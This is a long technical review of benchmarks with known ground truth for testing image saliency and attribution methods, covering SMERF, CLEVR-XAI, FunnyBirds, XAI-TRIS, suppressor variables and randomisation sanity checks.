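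In the third test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the classifier's outputs were almost the same with the dog as without it. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient still rated the dog's region much higher in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim count these as false alarms, but this is less certain than they suggest because they kept only the positive values of each map. If half of the dog's pixels raise the score and the other half lower it by the same amount, the dog has no overall effect, but a correct map of the individual pixels would still contain large positive values.

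Zhou and colleagues tested manipulations that could plausibly enter a real dataset unnoticed. They collected 1,200 Flickr photographs of each of several bird species, chose pairs of species that a classifier easily confuses, and randomised the labels. They then applied one of five changes to the images of one class: a watermark, blurring around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% exceeded 95% accuracy, which was only possible by using the manipulation because the labels were random.

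The score was the share of a map's total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell inside the manipulated area. For these networks it should have been close to 100%, but no method reached that consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates a pixel's importance by averaging over the orders in which pixels could be switched on. When the manipulated area covered 40% of the image, SHAP scored 69% on average, compared with 40% for a random map. A map that has its highest values on the watermark still scores well below 100% if it also has faint values scattered over the rest of the photograph.

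Other results from the same experiments are harder to explain by faint scatter. Methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a map may mislead people about why the classifier gave a negative answer. A network must have relied more on the manipulation as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP on watermarks showed a clear matching increase. SHAP was also worse at detecting faint watermarks than bold ones, although people are most likely to need help with faint ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it on a real classifier, by training a network that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it.

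### Rendered scenes

Photographs contain unplanned cues. Generating the whole image by computer lets an experimenter control what is in it, but makes it less realistic. *AttributionLab* (2023) defends this trade-off, arguing that a fully synthetic setting guarantees a valid test, even if it looks primitive compared with real data.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses 10,000 rendered scenes, each with three to ten simple solids on a grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Different questions about the same scene can concern different objects, so an explanation method cannot succeed by highlighting whatever stands out. For 39,761 simple questions, the ground truth is the one object the question asks about. A looser ground truth includes every object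 in the scene and excludes only the grey surface.

The correct region is harder to define for the 100,000 complex questions because they require several steps. To say how many objects are to the left of a grey cube, the network has to find the cube and then count the others. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that no single definition is right and provide several masks, each wider than the last. The narrowest contains only the cube, so it penalises a map that highlights the objects being counted. Simple questions can have a similar problem. If a scene also contains a large cyan sphere, the network may have to examine it to rule it out.

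Arras and colleagues score the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on the correct object. Rank accuracy selects the map's highest-valued pixels, as many as the object contains, and gives the fraction that fall on the object. The usual intersection over union selects pixels in the same way. They introduced both measures because intersection over union favours maps that cover the whole object, even though a network may use only part of it. Mass accuracy removes this bias, since a map concentrated on one corner of a cube can score 100%, but rank accuracy keeps it, because on any given image it ranks the maps in the same order as that version of intersection over union.

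They compared ten methods and report that some results contradict earlier comparisons. One reason for caution is that they tried several variants of each method on the benchmark itself and reported the best. SmoothGrad had 80 variants (five noise levels, four sample sizes and four formulas), whereas the plain gradient had two. A method with more variants has more chances of a good result, and a user without ground truth cannot choose the best variant this way.

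CLEVR-XAI leaves its images unaltered, so its ground truth depends on the argument that the grey surface carries no information. FunnyBirds directly tests which parts of an image a network relies on. Its designers drew four beaks, three eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six wings, which can form 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 of these as species. To estimate the beak's importance to a network, they remove it and record how far the score for the bird's species falls. They do the same for the other parts and compare the resulting order of importance with the one implied by the explanation map.

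A species may be recognisable from more than one subset of its five parts. Suppose either the beak and tail or the wings and feet are enough to identify it. One of the FunnyBirds scores accepts whichever sufficient set best fits the explanation, so a map that highlights the beak and tail would get full marks even if the network had used the wings and feet. Hesse and colleagues pair this score with others that are closer to the network's behaviour. They keep only the parts that the explanation marks as important and check that the network's answer stays the same, then remove those parts and check that it changes.

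Across 24 combinations of network and explanation method, the explanations tended to find the important areas, but all were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Integrated gradients had the best average among methods that work on all the tested networks. The order of methods varied with the network. For instance, RISE and input times gradient changed places.

BagNet, a classifier that examines small patches separately and adds up the results, received the highest overall score. This structure fits the way FunnyBirds estimates importance, which is to remove one part at a time and assume that each part contributes separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest that BagNet's structure may explain its success. An explanation of a network that combines the parts in a more complicated way could score lower without being less faithful.

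The most recent of these datasets replaces the plain backgrounds with crowded ones. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) places circles, squares and triangles, filled or hollow, on pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The dataset has six classes, and the shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position. Every class draws its backgrounds from the same pool, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. Four networks, two of them recent designs, reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes.

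This argument proves that the shape matters, but not which of its pixels matter. A network can tell a triangle from a square by the corners alone, and a map of the corners would then be correct even though it matches the full mask poorly. A hollow circle differs from a filled one in its missing fill, so a mask that covers only the drawn line excludes the pixels that distinguish the two. Domeniconi and colleagues inferred reliance from accuracy and did not alter individual parts of the shapes, which would have helped to show which pixels the network used.

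They used the dataset mainly to test the scores used on ordinary photographs. They ran ten attribution methods, measured how closely each map matched the mask, and checked which scores agreed with that measurement. Average Drop agreed least. It multiplies the photograph by the map and records how much confidence the classifier loses, so a map that rates every pixel as fully important leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect score. ROAD, which was more reliable, compares the effect of deleting the highest-rated pixels with that of deleting the lowest-rated ones, and fills the gaps using the surrounding pixels.

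ARCC, the score that Domeniconi and colleagues propose, had the best agreement. It combines ROAD with rewards for compact maps and for stable maps. But many of the shapes in this dataset are small, so a reward for compactness is likely to do well on it. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally.

### Regions and exact values

Most of these ground truths mark a region. They can show that a method highlighted the wrong thing, but not whether it gave the right amount of importance to each of two objects that both matter.

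Adding numbers to a mask does not establish which feature is decisive if the numbers are a matter of convention. In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) generated images of cells and gave 0.4 to pixels that show where the cell is and 0.9 to pixels that distinguish its type. They say they chose these regions by human judgement. For a plain round cell, the border gets the higher value. But other round cells also have a border, and they differ from the plain one by a bar across the middle. A network could recognise the plain cell by the absence of the bar, and a correct saliency map would then highlight the centre.

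Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, derive the values from the label itself. Their images contain up to two circles, two squares and two crosses, and the label is a number:

y = 0.55 × circles + 0.27 × squares + 0.18 × crosses

Each count is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a count of two circles is scaled to 1, an image with two circles and one square has the label 0.55 + 0.135 = 0.685, and each circle contributes 0.275. A network that predicts the label accurately for every combination of objects must give the circles this weight, however it works inside. A map that highlighted all three objects equally would pass a region test but fail this one, because the square contributes only 0.135.

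The values are unique only because the formula is a plain sum. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also use a version in which the circles contribute 0.55 × sin(π/2 × circles), so the first circle adds 0.39 and the second adds only 0.16. Removing either circle from a pair lowers the total by 0.16, but averaging each circle's contribution over the two orders of adding them gives 0.275. Both values are correct, so even an exact formula doesn't settle what "important" means. The problem is worse with yes-or-no labels, because removing an object often leaves the label unchanged.

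To check their ground truth, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared it with maps from LIME, which hides parts of an image in many combinations and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs. When they modified LIME to try every combination of hidden objects, its maps for a trained network were at most 0.09 from the ground truth, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst). With the fewest combinations, the distance was between 0.29 and 0.87. The close match is reassuring, but LIME estimates a weighted sum, and two of the three kinds of label are weighted sums or nearly so. Other methods may disagree with the ground truth because they define an object's contribution differently. The ground truth also does not determine how an object's contribution should be divided among its pixels.

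### Pixels that cancel noise

Region tests usually treat a pixel as irrelevant if it carries no information about the label. Domeniconi and colleagues, for example, count any attribution to the background as a definite error because the background does not predict the class. A classifier with two input pixels shows why this criterion is disputed.

Let the signal be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let the noise be drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Pixel a contains signal + noise, and pixel b contains only the noise. The best classifier computes a − b, which equals the signal, so it is always right. The best classifier that uses only a is right 69% of the time, and one that uses only b is right 50% of the time, since b is independent of the label. Statisticians call b a suppressor variable, and the example leaves open whether a saliency map should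 highlight it.

The case for highlighting b is that the classifier uses it. Suppose the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, so a = 4, b = 3 and the score, a − b, is 1. If a camera fault changes b to 5, the score becomes −1 and the answer flips. The gradient is 1 for a and −1 for b, so input times gradient gives 4 and −3, which add up to the score. A map that showed only a would suggest a different classifier, one that uses a alone and is right 69% of the time.

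The case against highlighting b is that people read a highlighted pixel as evidence for the class. Suppose a is the brightness of some tissue in an X-ray, b is a blank strip at the edge, and the noise is variation in exposure that affects both. The classifier uses the strip to correct for the exposure. If the exposure changes from 3 to 5, a rises from 4 to 6 and b from 3 to 5, so the score, a − b, is still 1. All the disease evidence is in a, and b reflects only the exposure. A doctor who saw the strip highlighted might look for signs of disease there and would find none.

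Both interventions are sound, but they test different things. Changing b alone tests whether the classifier uses that pixel, though it produces a combination that never occurs in the training data. Changing the exposure keeps the image realistic and tests whether the noise affects the answer. The classifier uses the pixel to prevent the noise from affecting its answer.

Zhou and colleagues argue that methods which measure what contributes to performance should not highlight features independent of the label, since relying on such features can only harm accuracy. This is true of their example, a white border added to images at random, because the border also carries no information about the other pixels, but it is false for b, which raises the accuracy from 69% to 100% when added to a. They also use a formula that divides credit for accuracy between two sets of features by averaging over the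 order in which the classifier receives them. Applied to the best attainable accuracies, it gives 15.5 points to b (½ × [(50 − 50) + (100 − 69)]), or 31% of the credit, and 34.5 points to a (½ × [(69 − 50) + (100 − 50)]).

If the test is meant to measure faithfulness, the ground truth should include b, because a mask that leaves it out will give correct maps lower scores. If the purpose is to discover which parts of an image carry information about a disease, leaving b out is right, but the test then measures something other than faithfulness. An experimenter can avoid this conflict by making the irrelevant pixels independent of both the label and the rest of the image. Crowded backgrounds do not meet this condition, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A filter detects the edge of a triangle by subtracting the background next to it, so a map that spills slightly over the edge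 may be faithful. Excluding a narrow band around each shape from the score would avoid lowering the map's score for this.

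## How complex the task should be

If a classifier only has to detect a white box on a plain background and its saliency map highlights something else, the explanation method is probably at fault, because little else can go wrong. A method that does highlight the box may still fail on a complex image such as a street scene. Success on the street scene is more relevant to real use, but a poor score there is harder to interpret. The method may be wrong, the classifier may have learned something its designer did not intend, or the scoring may use the wrong region.

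A task can be complex because its images contain many objects or a crowded background, because its labeling rule requires the classifier to combine several parts of the image, or because it has many classes. These properties can vary separately. For example, the *Where's Waldo?* pictures that Domeniconi and colleagues used are crowded, but the rule is simple because a single shape determines the class.

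### A letter and two boxes

Kim and colleagues, who raised the baseball-bat objection, built a benchmark called SMERF to vary the rule while keeping the images simple. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and a black background. It contains up to three white objects in random positions: a letter, a large box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small box of 4 × 4. There are three options for the letter (A, B or none) and two for each box (present or absent), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of images.

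They label these groups according to seven rules and train a separate network for each rule. Of the two simple rules, one assigns the label 1 if the large box is present, and the other assigns 0 to an A and 1 to a B. A third rule assigns 1 only if both boxes are present. The remaining four are conditional. In one of these, if the large box is present, the label is 1 when the small box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the large box is absent, the label is 0 for an A and 1 for a B. The other three exchange the roles of the objects.

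The rule that requires both boxes divides the twelve groups as follows. Each row covers three groups, one without a letter, one with an A and one with a B.

| Boxes in the image | Label | Objects a correct map highlights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| Small box only | 0 | None |
| Large box only | 0 | None |
| Both | 1 | Both boxes, but not the letter |

In nine of the twelve groups, no object should be highlighted. The label is 0 because a box is missing, and since the boxes appear in random positions, there is no particular place where the missing box should have been. A saliency map has no way to show this. Kim and colleagues therefore don't compute a score for the relevant objects in these groups, and only check whether the map wrongly highlights the letter. (Their published list of objects to avoid omits the letter in the two groups that combine it with the large box alone, apparently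 by mistake.)

A map that highlights a lone box may still be faithful. Suppose the network computes a score of 2 × (number of boxes) − 3 and gives the answer 1 if the score is positive. The score is −3 with no boxes and −1 with one. The box raises the score by 2 without changing the answer, so a method that explains the score should highlight it. SMERF does not penalise such a map, because its list of objects to avoid does not include the lone box.

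### Focus levels

SMERF's main score is the attribution focus level, which is the share of a map's total value that falls on a given object. The mass accuracy used with CLEVR-XAI is the same measure. The primary focus level is the total share for objects that matter to the label, and the secondary focus level is the total share for objects that don't. Neither includes the background, so the two levels add up to at most 1.

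Kim and colleagues count a map as a success if its primary level exceeds 0.5, which ensures that the relevant objects receive more than the irrelevant ones. They count it as a failure if its secondary level is higher than its primary level. A map with a primary level of 0.3 and a secondary level of 0.2 is neither, since half of its value is on the background.

They prefer this score to intersection over union because it takes faint highlighting into account. In their example, each pixel has a value of 1 in the relevant object, 0.8 in an irrelevant object, and 0.001 in the background. The focus level is 0.75 for the relevant object and 0.24 for the irrelevant one, so the score reflects the strong highlighting of the wrong object. Intersection over union keeps only the brightest pixels, so it gives the relevant object 1 and the irrelevant object 0.

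A focus level also depends on an object's size. If a map gives every pixel of both boxes the same value, the large box receives 100/116, or 86%, of the total. When only the small box matters, a map could give each pixel in the small box five times the value of each pixel in the large box and still fail. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the average value per pixel on relevant and irrelevant objects. This comparison also showed larger errors under complex rules.

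### Results for simple and complex rules

Under the two simple rules, most methods had an average primary focus level above 0.5, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, succeeded in every group that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

Adding irrelevant objects lowered the scores even though the rule stayed the same. When only the large box mattered, every method focused less on it if a letter was also present. So some of the apparent success on sparse images, such as a white box alone on a black background, is due to the methods having little else to highlight.

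The complex rules lowered the primary focus level of every method. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer, only just reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Under intersection over union, no method averaged above 0.5. Only one method, a variant of LRP, succeeded in every group under any complex rule, and it did so only when the label required both boxes.

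Results for some groups of images were much worse than the averages. Under the conditional rule described above, 13 of the 15 methods and variants did worst on images with the large box, no small box and the letter B. The label is 0 because of the boxes, but most of the maps highlighted the letter more. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods overall, highlighted nearly every object under all seven rules, so nobody could have told from its maps alone which rule the network had learned.

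A conditional rule also makes it harder to say which map is correct. Take an image with the large box, the letter A and no small box. Under SMERF, the correct map highlights only the large box. But the label would still be 0 if the large box were removed and only the A remained. A network could therefore classify the image correctly using the A and the absence of the small box, without using the large box. A map that highlighted the A would then be faithful, but SMERF would mark it as wrong.

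This objection does not apply to the group with the worst scores. If the letter is a B, removing the large box changes the label from 0 to 1, so the network has to use the box. A method that averages over the orders of adding the two objects would also give the letter some credit. If the network is undecided about an empty image (a score of 0.5), the letter's credit has size ½[(1 − 0.5) + 0] = 0.25 and the box's has size ½[(0.5 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 0.75. The box should still receive three times as much credit as the letter, so the low scores in this group are strong evidence of a real failure.

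Kim and colleagues also used different networks, with three convolutional layers for the simple rules and four larger ones for the complex rules, because smaller networks could not learn the complex rules accurately. The amount of training data also rose, from at most 24,000 images to 150,000 for the conditional rules. The networks trained on the simple rules answered correctly in every group, while accuracy under the complex rules fell to 90% in one group.

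The change of network particularly disadvantaged Grad-CAM. Each convolutional layer halves the resolution, so the last feature map shrinks from roughly 8 × 8 cells to 4 × 4. If Grad-CAM used the last layer, as it usually does, each cell covered 16 × 16 = 256 pixels in the complex tests. Even a map with a single active cell covering the whole large box could put at most 100/256, or 39%, of its value on the box, so it could not have passed the 0.5 threshold in those images however well it identified the relevant object.

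However, the drop from simple to complex rules also appeared with the standard networks AlexNet and VGG16, so the special networks cannot be the whole explanation. It also appeared in networks trained to resist deliberate small changes to the image, although this training improved the results of the gradient and SmoothGrad under simple rules. SMERF is therefore good evidence that saliency methods have difficulty with interactions between objects, but weaker evidence of how much these interactions worsen each method's results.

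### Whether synthetic scores are an upper bound

Kim and colleagues then made the images more complex by replacing the black background with random noise and, in a separate test, with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks still reached at least 93% accuracy on the stadium images. Both backgrounds lowered the methods' scores, and the photographs lowered them more. In the worst groups on the stadium images, every method scored far below 0.5 even under the simple rules. The complex rules still produced lower scores than the simple ones, but the difference was smaller than on the black background.

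"Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods" suggests from its results that SMERF scores are roughly "an optimistic upper bound" on performance in more complicated real-world settings, on the reasoning that a method that struggles with white boxes on black will do no better with real photographs. This is plausible, but the scores don't support a numerical bound.

Part of the drop may come from losing the black background, which gives some methods an advantage that the next section explains. The scores also depend on how much of the image the object fills. The large box covers 2.4% of a SMERF image, so a map spread evenly over the image has a primary focus level of 0.024. The objects in the photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used cover 18% of the image on average. A method's score could therefore be higher on real photographs than on SMERF images even if its maps were less faithful.

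Grad-CAM is probably an example. On ResNet-50, it placed 58% of its map's brightness on the objects in those photographs, which is more than it could have placed on the large box in SMERF's complex tests. This shows that a low score on small synthetic images can be due to their size, though not that Grad-CAM was more faithful on the photographs. The claim is more useful as a warning. A method that misses a conspicuous object under a simple rule needs to be investigated before anyone relies on it for photographs, but its synthetic score does not predict how well it will do on them.

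### Linear and nonlinear rules

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) varies both the rule and the background. Its images are also 64 × 64 pixels and contain T or L shapes made of four square blocks. It combines four rules with three backgrounds: independent noise, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels are similar, and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. This gives twelve datasets of 40,000 images each.

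The first rule is linear. A T near the top left means class 0, and an L near the bottom right means class 1, so a weighted sum of the pixels can separate the classes. In the second, the shapes have the same positions but multiply the background's values instead of being added to them. In the third, the shapes are added again but can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.

The fourth rule requires a classifier to combine two shapes, as it must in SMERF's complex tests. Both shapes appear in every image, and each is either brighter or darker than the background. The class is 0 if both are bright or both are dark, and 1 if one is bright and the other dark. All four combinations are equally common, so images with a bright T are split evenly between the classes.

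Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier (for the first rule only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The results varied so much that the researchers did not name a best method. Scores were usually lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise. The benchmark counts background pixels that cancel noise as irrelevant, so some of the drop may come from maps that correctly show the classifier using those pixels. But on smoothed backgrounds, under both the third and fourth rules, a simple edge filter that ignored the classifier located the shapes more accurately than nearly all the methods.

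More complex rules did not always produce worse maps. The convolutional network's maps for shapes that moved and rotated had some of the highest scores in the study. Clark and colleagues advise caution about this result because they had made the shapes more visible until the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy. On independent noise, the weight of the shape relative to the background was 0.03 for the linear rule and 0.575 for the moving shapes. The moving shapes were also half as thick, so the comparison changed the shapes' visibility and size as well as the rule.

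They suggest keeping the visibility constant instead. It would have to be high enough for a network to learn the hardest rule, which would make the easiest rule very easy to learn. That is acceptable if the purpose is to find out how the rule itself affects the explanation.

A method that does well on a simple task may do worse on a more complex one, as happened with PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed partly to ignore noise-cancelling pixels. Both did well on the linear rule but worse when the shapes moved. They did best of all on the fourth rule, but this may have little to do with recognising an interaction, because the methods tend to reproduce the shapes of both classes, and under that rule both shapes are always present and relevant.

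A feature's visibility can also affect attribution maps of ordinary photographs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell dogs from cats after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. They trained a second set of networks with the watermark on half of each class, and a third set without it. All five attribution methods they tested highlighted the watermark however the network had been trained. Whether a test image contained a watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted the watermark area, while the type of training explained at most 3%.

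Some of those maps may have been right. The networks trained without watermarks separated cats from dogs less well when watermarks appeared in the test images, so the watermarks did affect their output. But the result means that a task with only one conspicuous object is a poor test, because a method may highlight that object whether or not the classifier has learned to rely on it. The task should include an equally conspicuous but irrelevant object.

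In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) test explanation methods on symbols instead of images. Logical operations such as AND and OR determine the label, and some inputs have no effect on it. A method makes an error if it ranks one of these irrelevant inputs above an input needed for the answer. No method they tested captured all the necessary information in every situation, so explanation methods can fail even without crowded images.

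Their analysis, like one of the FunnyBirds scores, allows for more than one correct explanation. If the rule is "a OR b" and both are true, either input alone is a smallest sufficient explanation, and the complete set of relevant inputs contains both.

### Small benchmarks and large networks

The smallest of these benchmarks replaces the image with a line of 40 numbers. In *SVEA*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis use MNIST-1D, a set of 5,000 artificial signals in ten classes that stand for the digits. Each signal contains a 12-point pattern that has been shifted, distorted and mixed with noise. The classifier is a convolutional network with 13,960 parameters and an accuracy of 87.7%.

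To score an attribution method, they cut a 12-point window around the highest value in each of its maps, then train a linear classifier on the windows alone and measure its accuracy. A linear classifier trained on the full signals reaches only 29.7% because the position of the pattern varies. A good map should centre the window on the pattern, making the task easier. Training the linear classifier takes about 18 seconds on an ordinary processor.

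| Method | Accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|
| RISE | 66.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 65.1% |
| SISE | 61.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 59.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 47.6% |
| Score-CAM | 42.1% |
| XGrad-CAM | 39.3% |
| Gradient | 32.7% |

The difference between RISE and integrated gradients is too small to rank them. With 1,000 test signals, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The score rewards consistency as well as faithfulness. A rule that always centred the window on the tallest peak in the signal might align the patterns well without using the network. The table has no such baseline, nor one for randomly placed windows.

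Sattarzadeh and colleagues warn that the ranking may not apply to larger networks. On large images, RISE's maps become noisy and slow to compute. Integrated gradients tends to produce scattered maps when the network responds to complicated combinations of pixels, and Grad-CAM's maps become blurry in deep networks.

The results of Nishankar and colleagues allow a rough check of whether SVEA's ranking holds on photographs. Five of the methods in the table also appear in their pointing game on ImageNet, which likewise depends only on the highest point in each map. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did best of the five, followed by integrated gradients with 0.92, while RISE and the gradient both scored 0.82. RISE, which had the highest score in SVEA, tied for last among all eleven methods they tested on that network. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about −0.2 for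 the five shared methods, so SVEA was not a useful guide to their order on the photographs. Five methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the baseball-bat objection applies to this pointing game too.

Network size may matter even when the design is similar. Grad-CAM's pointing accuracy was 0.70 on an EfficientViT with about 9 million parameters and 0.55 on one with about 24 million. Nishankar and colleagues did not vary size on its own, so they do not attribute the difference to it.

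Tests with known ground truth only partly cover these networks. Domeniconi and colleagues included Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, but gave them a simple rule. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) supplements XAI-TRIS with artificial lesions in brain scans, where the shapes are more irregular and the background is anatomical. In September 2026, *HiLRP* still described ground-truth benchmarks such as FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI as narrow and focused mainly on convolutional models. None of the benchmarks described so far tests a conditional rule on a large transformer, so the effect of complex rules on explanations of such networks remains unknown.

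### Raising one kind of complexity at a time

When an experimenter changes several parts of a task at once, a lower score is hard to explain, as the SMERF and XAI-TRIS results show. The experimenter can avoid this by starting with a simple task and changing the rule, the images and the number of classes one at a time.

1. **Choose the network and objects for the hardest task.** Find a network that can learn the most complex version, and objects that are large and visible enough for it to do so. Use the same network design, object sizes and contrast throughout. Check that Grad-CAM's grid is fine enough for the smallest object, or leave Grad-CAM out of the comparison.

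2. **Build the simplest useful version.** Use two classes, a plain background that is not black, one relevant object and one irrelevant object of equal size and brightness. Confirm by changing each object that the classifier relies on the right one. If a method fails here, check its settings before going further.

3. **Change only the rule.** Require two objects together, then let one object determine which of the others counts. Before scoring a group of images, remove each object in turn, and also in combination, to see whether the rule allows more than one correct explanation. Report the worst group as well as the average.

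4. **Return to the simple rule and change only the images.** Add irrelevant objects first, then independent noise, smoothed noise and finally photographs. At each stage, run an edge filter and a random map through the same scoring.

5. **Return to the simple images and add classes.** Check again what the classifier uses, because a new class can change the rule. A network that separates circles from triangles can look for any corner. When squares are added, it needs some feature that distinguishes their corners from those of a triangle, so the correct region may change too.

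6. **Combine the changes.** Their effects may not simply add up. In SMERF, the difference between simple and complex rules was smaller on the stadium photographs than on black, so neither change alone would have predicted the result of both.

If each of the three kinds of complexity has three levels, changing them one at a time requires 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 versions of the task, while testing every combination requires 27. Training five networks per version, to allow for differences in training, requires 35 networks instead of 135. Including the version with all three kinds of complexity at their highest level requires five more.

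When a score falls from one version of the task to the next, the experimenter should first check the classifier's accuracy on the affected group of images. If accuracy is still high, the experimenter should check whether removing the supposedly decisive object still changes the output. If it does, the map may reflect another legitimate definition of importance, such as one that divides credit between the box and the letter. If the map is wrong under every reasonable definition, that is good evidence against the method, and the experimenter knows which change to the task exposed the error.

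## When the task decides the result

The result of a test meant to measure a property of explanation methods can depend partly on a property of the images. The best-documented case is the randomisation test, which needs no ground truth or annotators.

### Maps from a random network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map cannot explain what a network has learned if it looks the same for a network that has learned nothing. They compute a map for a trained network, replace its weights with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image. If the two maps are nearly identical, the method fails the test, because its maps cannot help anyone find errors in the network.

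The main version of the test randomises the layer nearest the output first, then the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network is random. Another version shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, although it does no better than chance on new images. It then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

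They applied these tests to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and to small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing. The table shows the results for random weights.

| Method | Effect on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Large change | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Large change | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Almost no change | Fail |
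| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the picture looks similar | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the maps' values. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random. Rank correlations that ignored the signs reflected this similarity, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

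Training the network on random labels gave similar results. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially, whereas guided backpropagation still assigned positive values to most of a digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed with edge detectors, which produce strikingly similar pictures without using a network. An object's edges are often where a viewer expects the important pixels to be, so the viewer can mistake a picture of edges for an explanation.

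Adebayo and colleagues describe their work as a stepping stone rather than a verdict on existing methods. Sarpong and Commey similarly call the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both checks and still be useless in practice.

### Why guided backpropagation changes so little

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain the failure mathematically. In a random network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has a weight pattern w, with one weight per pixel, and is active on image x if w · x > 0. The gradient adds up the patterns of the active units, but about half have a negative sign, so they largely cancel and leave noise.

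Guided backpropagation discards the units with a negative signal. The patterns that remain all overlap positively with the image, and their other components average out because the weights are random. With enough units, the sum approaches the image itself:

R(x) ≈ x

where R(x) is the map, scaled to the same overall size as the image. Nie and colleagues had proved a similar result for guided backpropagation alone. Zheng and colleagues extend it to a wider class of methods that discard negative terms, including a common variant of LRP.

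This proof covers only the random network. The trained network's patterns are not random, and training may have led it to ignore part of the image. The two networks' maps will look alike if the trained network also needs everything that is visible, and whether it does depends on the task.

### Yona and Greenfeld's reply

On some images, the same map can be correct for both networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of an MNIST image, which contains only a digit. The trained network has to use the digit, so a correct map highlights it. A random network may also respond to the digit, because the rest of the image is empty. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the method is faithful to each network. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same effect in ImageNet, whose photographs often show a single centred object that matches the label.

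They express the problem as a causal diagram with four parts: the task, the image, the network and the map. The task determines which images the experimenter uses and what the trained network has learned, so arrows run from the task to the image and to the network. Two more arrows run from the image and the network to the map. The network and the map are therefore connected by a second route, which goes back to the task and then through the image. Yona and Greenfeld argue that this route confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to take the difference between the maps for each task separately, then average over tasks:

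Λ(x) = Σₜ [R(x; Mₜ) − R(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here R(x; Mₜ) is the map for a network trained on task t, R(x; M′) is the map for a random network, and the last factor is the probability that image x came from task t. If Λ is not zero, the method's maps depend on the network.

Their first experiment shows how the formula works. In one task, the network names an MNIST digit. In the other, the experimenter deletes the lower half of each digit with probability ½, and the network decides whether the digit is complete. If the two tasks are equally likely, a complete digit is twice as likely to come from the first task, so the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the maps is about zero on the first task, as Adebayo and colleagues found. On the second task it is large, so Λ is not zero and the method passes.

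"Confounding" may be the wrong word here, because the experimenter replaces the network and keeps the image, and any change in the map is therefore an effect of the replacement. But the formula shows that the size of this effect can vary between tasks. This means a result of zero on one task cannot prove that a method ignores the network on every task, which is enough to support Yona and Greenfeld's argument.

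Their other tasks used images with more than one object. They added a rectangle or an empty circle to some MNIST images and left others unchanged. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. In the example maps, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The maps for a random network looked different from those for either trained network.

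The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs joined together in random positions. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was the class of the photograph from the first group. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among the five classes. In an example with an espresso, both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network. They highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs.

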